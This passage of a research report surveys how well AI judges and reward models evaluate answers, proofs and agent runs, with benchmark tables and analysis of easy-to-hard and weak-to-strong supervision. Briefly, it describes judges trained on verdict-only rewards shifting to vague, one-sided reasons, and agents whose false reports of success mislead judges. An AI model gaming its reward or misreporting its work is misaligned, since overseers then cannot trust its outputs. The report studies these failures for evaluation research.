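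Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare several trained judges, including two versions of their own, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Their overall JudgeBench column averages the four categories equally for some judges and weights them by number of pairs for others. The last column below uses the weighted average for every judge.

| Judge | Training data or method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, knowledge | JudgeBench, coding | JudgeBench, all pairs |
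|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Writes its own criteria for each question, then applies them | 83.9 | 76.0 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| GRAM-R² | Over a million preference and reasoning examples | 85.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 84.9 |
| Principles-Qwen32B | Picks the relevant rules from an annotated set of judging principles | 86.2 | 74.6 | 90.5 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict reward | Expert preferences, rewarding only the verdict | 84.9 | 65.6 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
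| Qwen3-30B, verdict and reasons | The same preferences, rewarding the reasons too | 87.1 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 82.0 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues report 82.0% for their own judge, which they claim is the best JudgeBench result, and 81.0% for GRAM-R², but GRAM-R² is ahead when every judge's average is weighted the same way. The scores come from several papers, which may not all use the same rule for scoring the two answer orders. RM-R1's scores on mathematics and coding, for instance, do not correspond to a whole number of pairs. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

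GRAM-R², which had by far the most training data, scored 91% on knowledge but only 62% on coding. Broad training data may supply some of the facts that reasoning can't, but checking a program requires working through it carefully.

Training a model to judge doesn't always make it a better judge. Jiang and colleagues tested three 14-billion-parameter models that different developers had built from the same reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The original averaged 64.7% on CodeJudgeBench. RM-R1, trained to judge, averaged 63.1%. DeepCoder, trained to write code, averaged 66.0%, and Nvidia's AceReason, trained to solve math problems and then coding problems, averaged 73.9%. At 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 scored five points below the model it was built from. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contains too little code and too many general preferences.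 The results also suggest that training a model to solve problems can improve its judging more than training it to judge.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The training procedure has a weakness because the judge has only two possible verdicts. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A correct answer to an open-ended mathematics problem is good evidence, because a guess is almost never right.

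Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the answers with probability *g* and otherwise tosses a coin. Its verdict is right with probability (1 + *g*)/2, and the share of rewarded critiques that were only guesses is

(1 − *g*)/(1 + *g*).

Guesses make up 11% of the rewarded critiques when *g* is 0.8 and 67% when *g* is 0.2. Training reinforces every token of a rewarded critique, so on hard pairs it would mostly reinforce reasoning from critiques whose verdicts were right by chance.

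Lucky guesses can also inflate benchmark scores. If o3-mini at high effort guessed on the JudgeBench pairs it couldn't judge, and kept each guess when the order of the answers was swapped, its 67 failures would come with about 67 lucky successes. It would then have been able to judge only 62% of the pairs, although it scored 81%. If it guessed again after each swap, the figure would be about 75%.

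Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with those of human experts. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of pairs for which experts recorded a preference and their reasons, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a model's main criticisms matched the expert's. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. But on mathematics problems, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

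One example concerns two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge described both as factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The expert also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors that the judge had missed, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues developed a finer measure called rationale consistency. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, asked 19 models for their five most important reasons, and had another model match the two lists, with each reason matching at most one point. The score is the average share of the expert's points that the model also found. The best models scored about 0.4.

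OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the right answer. o3's rationale mentioned that the rejected answer broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini's rationale listed the winner's emojis as a strength, along with its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but included no character count. Of the expert's four points, o3's rationale included three and o3-mini's included none.

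These figures probably overstate how often a judge's reasons are bad. Two experts would list somewhat different points, and both lists could be valid. HelpSteer3 also includes many matters of taste, which leave more room for disagreement than a wrong step in a proof. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini and what happened during training are stronger reasons to worry.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. Its critiques shifted from citing specific evidence to making vague claims, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. These results can be explained without a hidden goal, because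 careful checking earned no more reward than a plausible shortcut, so training did not preserve it.

Their remedy multiplies two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The second is higher when the judge's list of reasons contains more of the expert's points and puts them nearer the top. For each reason that matches one of the expert's points, they find the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. They then add these shares and divide by the number of points the expert made. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

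With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The reward measured agreement with experts, so the higher consistency is unsurprising, but verdict accuracy on JudgeBench also improved, from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger model and from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller one. On creative writing, which was outside the training domain and annotated by a different group of people, the combined reward mainly prevented a decline. Consistency there was 0.24 before training, 0.25 with the combined reward, and 0.17 with the verdict reward.

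Both methods depend on expert-written explanations, which are expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match an expert's, and used its predictions for pairs that had only a preference label. They report results comparable to those obtained with human critiques for every pair.

Models judged whether a critique was sound much more accurately when they could compare its main points with a human critique than when they were asked directly. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues had checked themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73% to 92% with the comparison, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 49% to 86%.

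## Which comparisons are still hard for the strongest judges?

GPT-6 gets 93% of JudgeBench pairs right, but the strongest judges still miss many errors in long proofs, research papers and records of agents' work. Few of these judges score close to chance on this material. Most near-chance results come from older models or from questions on which experts disagree.

In most of the newer tests, a judge labels one piece of work at a time as correct or incorrect. The best measure for these verdicts is balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues also used. It averages the share of correct work the judge accepts and the share of incorrect work it rejects, so a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 50%.

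### Checking olympiad solutions step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find mistakes in strong models' mathematics. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 of the solutions. Nearly four fifths of these answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, where knowing a final answer would not help a verifier.

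Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, used a result without proper justification, or followed from an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

The team tested 29 verifiers on two tasks. In the first, the verifier labeled every step, and a solution passed only if the verifier accepted all of its steps. In the second, the verifier named the first wrong step or answered that there was none. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole answer.

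| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 49.4 |

The weak language models did badly because they accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted about 94% and 21%. These percentages are derived from each model's score and the harmonic mean of the two rates behind it, both of which Pandit and colleagues report.

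A verifier with no information can score 50% in the last column by always answering that there is no error, which is nearly what Llama did. A verifier that named steps at random would score much lower, because a solution has about nine steps. Gemini and GPT-4.1 have almost the same score in this column, but Gemini found the first wrong step in about half of the faulty solutions and GPT-4.1 in about one in eight.

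Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On most problems, a model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as capable as the model it checks.

However, the comparison favours the verifier. If a verifier accepts every step, the share it labels correctly equals the share of steps that are correct, and it scores higher as soon as it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. With GPT-4.1's error rates, a verifier would label 63% of all steps correctly, more than the 58% that were correct, even though it would be close to chance at telling right steps from wrong ones. GPT-5's error rates would give 88%, which is much better evidence that checking was easier than solving. The labelling rule raises even that figure somewhat, because a verifier that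 catches one mistake can reject every later step that depends on it.

### Whole proofs at university level

Hard2Verify is more than a year old, and newer judges have been tested on harder mathematics. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for undergraduate and early graduate problems, and experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 expert-labelled proofs, some of which answer questions from doctoral qualifying exams.

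| Test | Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDBench | GPT-5.2 Pro | about 91% | 38.0% | 0.53 |
| QEDBench | Llama 4 Maverick | about 98% | 74.8% | 0.23 |
| AdvancedMathBench | GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.52 |
| AdvancedMathBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| AdvancedMathBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.43 |
| AdvancedMathBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.34 |

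(The two approximate figures follow from the judges' overall pass rates and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.)

None of these judges is at chance, but Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs. It was one of the best of the eleven models at writing proofs, so a lack of mathematical ability does not explain this weakness. The judges with the fewest false acceptances also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs.

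Judges look somewhat worse on both tests than they would on ordinary work. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, which removed the easy cases. QEDBench counts a proof as flawed if experts scored it below 0.9 out of 1, so some of its flawed proofs are nearly right.

A judge can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete explanations.

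### When the judge has a correct proof to compare with

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026), Grayzel gave five judges an olympiad problem, a correct proof and a candidate proof, and compared their verdicts with human grades. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 of 7 marks. The validation sample had 200 candidate proofs.

| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Rank correlation with human marks | Cost of 200 verdicts |
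|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.70 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Fails every proof | 71.5% | – | $0 |

Most of the proofs were failures, which makes chance agreement more likely and the 85% less impressive. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.68 for Claude.

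The two best cheap judges were statistically no worse than the expensive ones at deciding pass or fail. They were worse at ranking proofs by quality, and Grayzel recommends a frontier judge for that. All the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 marks, which limited how closely they could match the human ranking.

The reference proof probably helped the judges a lot, but nobody has a correct proof of an open problem to give them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested judges on competition proofs without references and found that smaller models were up to about 10% behind frontier models in accuracy and 25% less consistent. Specialised prompts removed most of the gap, so the smaller models had more ability than a general prompt brought out.

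### Finding the errors in a research paper

A referee has to find every serious error in a paper without knowing how many there are. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test of this kind with 717 known issues in 200 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 11 models, found 77.4% of the issues. It found every issue in 92 papers, while no other model did so in more than 49. But it described 42% of the issues exactly right, including their severity, and got everything right in 12% of the papers.

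Models were weakest at detecting when a paper's text claimed more than its mathematics proved. On average, they found 35% of these overclaims, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. Overclaims may be harder to find because the reader has to compare two distant parts of the paper, whereas a false lemma has a counterexample.

A test on psychology papers gave a similar result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers, and the best system caught 71 of them. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence might have scored higher.

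Some errors get past repeated checks by the newest models. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking system that runs on existing models. In all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

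In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra likewise missed an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. These are selected successes, so they don't provide an error rate for OSVerify or for the models that missed the errors. But they show that several clean reviews are weak evidence that a research proof is correct. Because OSVerify uses frontier models, they also suggest that such models can find errors that an ordinary review misses.

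### Judging agents' tool calls

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which an agent carries out a request by calling software tools, often in a particular order. They wrote each request at three levels of difficulty by making it vaguer without changing the correct sequence of calls. A program marked each agent's calls from 0 to 1 on four aspects, such as whether the agent chose the right tools, and the judges marked the same aspects 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the two sets of marks.

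The table averages the results over the five models that acted as agents.

| Judge | Easy, no reference | Hard, no reference | Easy, with reference | Hard, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0 | 79.7 | 88.4 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6 | 78.3 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 80.9 |

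Without a reference, all the judges lost about 11 or 12 points between easy and hard requests and ended up within two points of each other. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling of 77% to 82% that a more capable judge cannot raise.

The team gives 50% as the expected score of an uninformed judge, but that assumes the judge assigns marks at random. The prompt without a reference told judges to give full marks by default. A judge that always gave full marks would have an alignment equal to the agents' average mark, so if the agents earned 80% on hard requests, it would score 80% without reading any calls. The similar scores may therefore partly reflect a shared tendency to give full marks. When the team changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by no more than a point for the other three.

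A correct reference helped QwQ-32B but lowered the average alignment of Gemini and GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these two judges marked down workable sequences whose order differed from the reference. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was the same when the reference came from an unrelated task. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

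### Did the agent finish the job?

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, and a judge has to decide from the record whether the agent did what the user wanted. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The hard set contains 284 runs, mostly from those disputed cases, and the agent failed in 70% of the 284.

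| Judge | All runs, accuracy | Hard runs, accuracy | Hard runs, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Always answers "failed" | 56.8 | 69.7 | 50.0 |

On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of 27 judges, but a judge that always answered "failed" would have matched it. Claude had better balanced accuracy than such a judge, well above chance, because it recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were close to chance. GPT-5 rejected more than half of the successful runs, while GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failed ones.

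The most common error for every judge was accepting unfinished work, which made up about two thirds of all errors. Judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agents' descriptions of their thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, but changing which screenshots the judges saw shifted it by less than half a point. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show otherwise.

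More reasoning raised the score of the weakest judge tested by a few points but barely helped the strongest ones. This fits with the judges' errors, which came from misleading accounts that longer reasoning does not correct.

### Is the next step even possible?

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on individual steps of an agent's run. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people labelled every step. For each step, the judge had to identify which subgoal it was aimed at and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A subgoal is infeasible if, for instance, it requires a menu option that does not exist.

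The table gives macro-F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Question about each step | No reasoning | Maximum reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Macro-F1 is not pairwise accuracy, and 62 does not mean that the judge was right 62% of the time. For each possible label, such as "infeasible", precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. Then

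F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels. A rare label counts as much as a common one.

People labelled 15.3% of the steps infeasible. A judge that called every step feasible would be right 85% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 46, the average of an F1 of 92 for "feasible" and 0 for "infeasible". Flipping a coin would score about 43, and labelling a random 15.3% of the steps infeasible would score 50. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62 to 68, above all three baselines but well below the 91.6 that people scored.

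More reasoning made this judge much better at recognising completed subgoals and slightly worse at recognising impossible ones. It labelled 9.7% of steps infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. If its scores were calculated over all the steps pooled, it found about a third of the infeasible steps without reasoning and about a fifth at maximum effort.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, because an option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. But two people who labelled the steps independently agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, so most of the gap must come from the judge.

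### Science, medicine and law

The clearest chance-level results of 2026 concern scientific ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They then tested whether judges could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, where chance is 50%.

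| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on the ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on the ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The trained models show that a fairly small model can learn the pattern in the ratings, which the other two judges did not detect. OpenAI's o4-mini rated each idea separately and gave most of them similar marks. This probably explains its scores below 50%, since equal marks don't predict a winner.

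However, these ratings are opinions, and the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. As a rough human comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two peer reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two conference papers was better. Neither of the untrained judges is among the strongest of 2026.

AI judges do better on other tests of scientific judgment. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test included only ten pairs of reports. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three strong models picked the more heavily cited of two papers 84.4% of the time. Citation counts can be checked, but the models may have already known some of the papers.

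In medicine, judges did well when the error was definite. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on records with planted faults, such as wrong doses. The best single judges reached 0.81 on a measure equivalent to Youden's index. A judge that flagged about 84% of the faulty records and 2.5% of the sound ones would get that score. But if only 1% of real records contained a fault, three quarters of that judge's warnings would be false.

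Judges did much worse at ranking clinical AI tools. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared their rankings with those of medical specialists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47. GPT-5.5's score means that it put roughly 40% of the pairs of tools in the specialists' order. It also strongly preferred its own answers. Still, the judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best.

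Disagreement among experts limits what such tests can show. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that on complex tasks such as diagnosis, agreement between judges and physicians ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, while agreement among physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

The problem is worse in legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested AI judges on analyses of human-rights cases, and their marks correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. But the three human annotators' exact marks for comprehensiveness agreed barely more than chance would predict, so no judge could match the consensus closely on that criterion.

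### Which results are near chance?

Each score below is comparable only with the chance level in its own row. A dash means that there is no comparable human score.

| Task | Judge | Date | Score | Chance level | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of olympiad solutions | GPT-5 | Oct 2025 | 86.5% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Imperfect |
| Steps of olympiad solutions | GPT-4.1 | Oct 2025 | 56.2% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Near chance |
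| University proofs | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 76.1% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Imperfect |
| University proofs | Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 67.2% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Imperfect |
| Olympiad proofs, with reference | GPT-OSS-120B | Aug 2026 | 87.5% agreement | 71.5% if it fails every proof | – | Imperfect |
| Issues in mathematics papers | GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | 77.4% found | Undefined without false alarms | – | Imperfect |
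| Tool calls, hard, no reference | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 79.7% alignment | 50% for random marks, possibly far higher for full marks | 92.7% | Unclear |
| Computer-use runs, hard set | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 69.7% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Imperfect |
| Computer-use runs, hard set | GPT-5 | 2026 | 53.8% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Near chance |
| Feasibility of a subgoal | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 61.9 to 67.5 macro-F1 | 43 to 50 | 91.6 | Imperfect, far below people |
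| Novelty of research ideas | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | June 2026 | 49% pairwise accuracy | 50% | 61% between peer reviewers, on papers | Near chance |
| Planted clinical faults | Gemma 3 27B | Nov 2026 | about 90% balanced accuracy | 50% | – | Imperfect |
| Ranking of clinical AI tools | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | −0.20 Kendall's tau | 0 | – | No better than chance |

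## Do reward models trained on easy problems work on hard ones?

Experts can label solutions to hard problems only slowly, and they can't label solutions to problems that nobody knows how to check. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a reward model on human labels only for problems that people can check reliably, then using it to score solutions to harder ones. The harder problems they had in mind included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions of which only one had been solved by 2024.

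The proposal works only if the features of correctness that the reward model learned on easy problems still separate right from wrong solutions on hard ones, and training doesn't guarantee this. For example, correct solutions to school problems might have sound arithmetic and end in a whole number. On an olympiad problem, a whole-number answer may not indicate correctness. Sound arithmetic still matters there, but if a strong model never makes arithmetic slips and goes wrong only by missing a case, a reward model that checks arithmetic will score its right and wrong solutions alike. Its pairwise accuracy would then be near chance, which is why the 2024 results cast doubt on the proposal.

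Sun, Yu and colleagues hoped that reward models trained on easy problems would work on hard ones, because a hard solution is a chain of smaller steps, and each step may be no harder to check than a step in an easy solution. They therefore relied mainly on process reward models, which score every step.

### Training on the easier levels of MATH

The MATH dataset sorts 12,500 competition problems into five difficulty levels. The team used the solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They fine-tuned Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters, on the solutions to the easy problems. They also trained reward models from the same base models, using labels for the steps in solutions to easy problems. People labelled the steps in one version, and a program estimated the labels in the other.

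They first used the reward models to select answers. The policy generated many solutions to each problem, and weighted voting added up the scores of the solutions that reached the same final answer, then chose the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test using weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, while majority voting over 256 solutions solved 43% to 46%. Choosing the single solution with the highest score worked only about as well as majority voting.

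They then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on its first try after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Human step labels: easy | Human step labels: hard | Automatic step labels: easy | Automatic step labels: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
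| Easy questions, answer key | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| All questions, answer key for all | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| All questions, answer key for easy ones, easy-trained reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The last row has the best score in every column, so training with labels from easy problems alone beat training with answers to every problem. Over all 500 problems, the better of that row's two models scored 34.0%, while the best earlier model, which used all levels, scored 33.0%.

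The gains on the hard problems, however, were small. The percentages imply 262 hard test problems, so reinforcement learning with the reward model added seven solved problems in one version and three in the other. Both gains are smaller than the sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way.

Beating the baseline trained with the full answer key is weak evidence that the reward model judged hard solutions well. Training on hard questions with a correct answer key made the model worse at hard problems, probably because a model that solves one in eight of them rarely earns a reward. The last row adds hard questions and step scores at the same time, so the table can't separate their effects.

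Another of the team's experiments, which used iterative DPO to train the policy on pairs of better and worse solutions, comes closer to separating them. With automatic step labels and only easy questions, the model solved 16.0% of hard problems, the same as the best PPO result. When the team added hard questions without an answer key, the score fell to 10.7%. This comparison went against the proposal, although it is only one pair of runs.

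The difficulty gap between levels 3 and 4 may also be small. Before any reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned only on easy solutions solved 12.2% and 14.9% of the hard problems, while models fine-tuned on all levels solved 9.9% and 13.7%. If worked solutions to hard problems didn't help the solver, a reward model had little missing supervision to replace.

A smaller coding experiment gives better evidence for the proposal. The team trained reward models on introductory programming questions, then had them choose one of 16 programs for each question at the introductory, interview and competition levels. Dividing the improvement over a random choice by the largest possible improvement gives a rough measure of selection skill at each level.

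| Policy and reward model | Question level | Random choice | Reward model's choice | At least one of 16 correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 11.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29% |
| 7B | Interview | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 44% |
| 7B | Competition | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 34B | Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| 34B | Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
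| 34B | Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The share does not fall consistently as questions get harder. The interview rows cover 300 questions, but the competition rows cover only 100, so the competition results depend on one to three extra successes. The reward models may have rejected obviously broken programs, which weak policies often write, instead of finding subtle errors.

### Labels from a weaker model

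Sun, Yu and colleagues assumed that the easy labels were correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related problem, in which the labels cover every example but come from a supervisor that makes mistakes. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new data, and trained a larger model on its labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

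gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor)/(ceiling − weak supervisor).

The student is the larger model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor predicts 60% of human preferences correctly and the ceiling predicts 75%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap would score 61.5%.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found that when a strong reward model was trained on a weaker model's labels for ChatGPT preference data, it recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches with ground-truth labels. The figure almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On ordinary language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. The researchers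 did not know why reward modelling went so much worse.

The team raised recovery on the preference data to between 30% and 40% by combining two changes. They first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people preferred, and they stopped training when accuracy on correct labels peaked. Developers who have no correct labels cannot make the second change. The team also tried passing labels up through models of intermediate size, which helped on chess puzzles but made no difference for reward models.

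The team also used the chess puzzles to test training on easy examples directly. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, a measure of difficulty based on how often people solve it. The team trained models to find the best move in puzzles rated below a cut-off, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on those above 2,000 they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Although these models were solvers rather than reward models, the results show that training on easy problems can help with moderately harder ones but not with much harder ones.

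Later work has recovered much more of the gap between weak and strong models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. On chat data, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week. The Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they had not used in the search.

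However, the agents received a score based on correct labels after every attempt, which a team supervising a model on problems that nobody can check would not have. The best method also gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, although that was a single early trial. The low figures from 2023 are not a limit on what weak labels can achieve, but it is still uncertain whether the new methods work on large models.

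### Accuracy as problems get harder

ProcessBench measures how process reward models perform as problems get harder. Its problems range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). For each solution, the reward model must identify the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports results on this benchmark.

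| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
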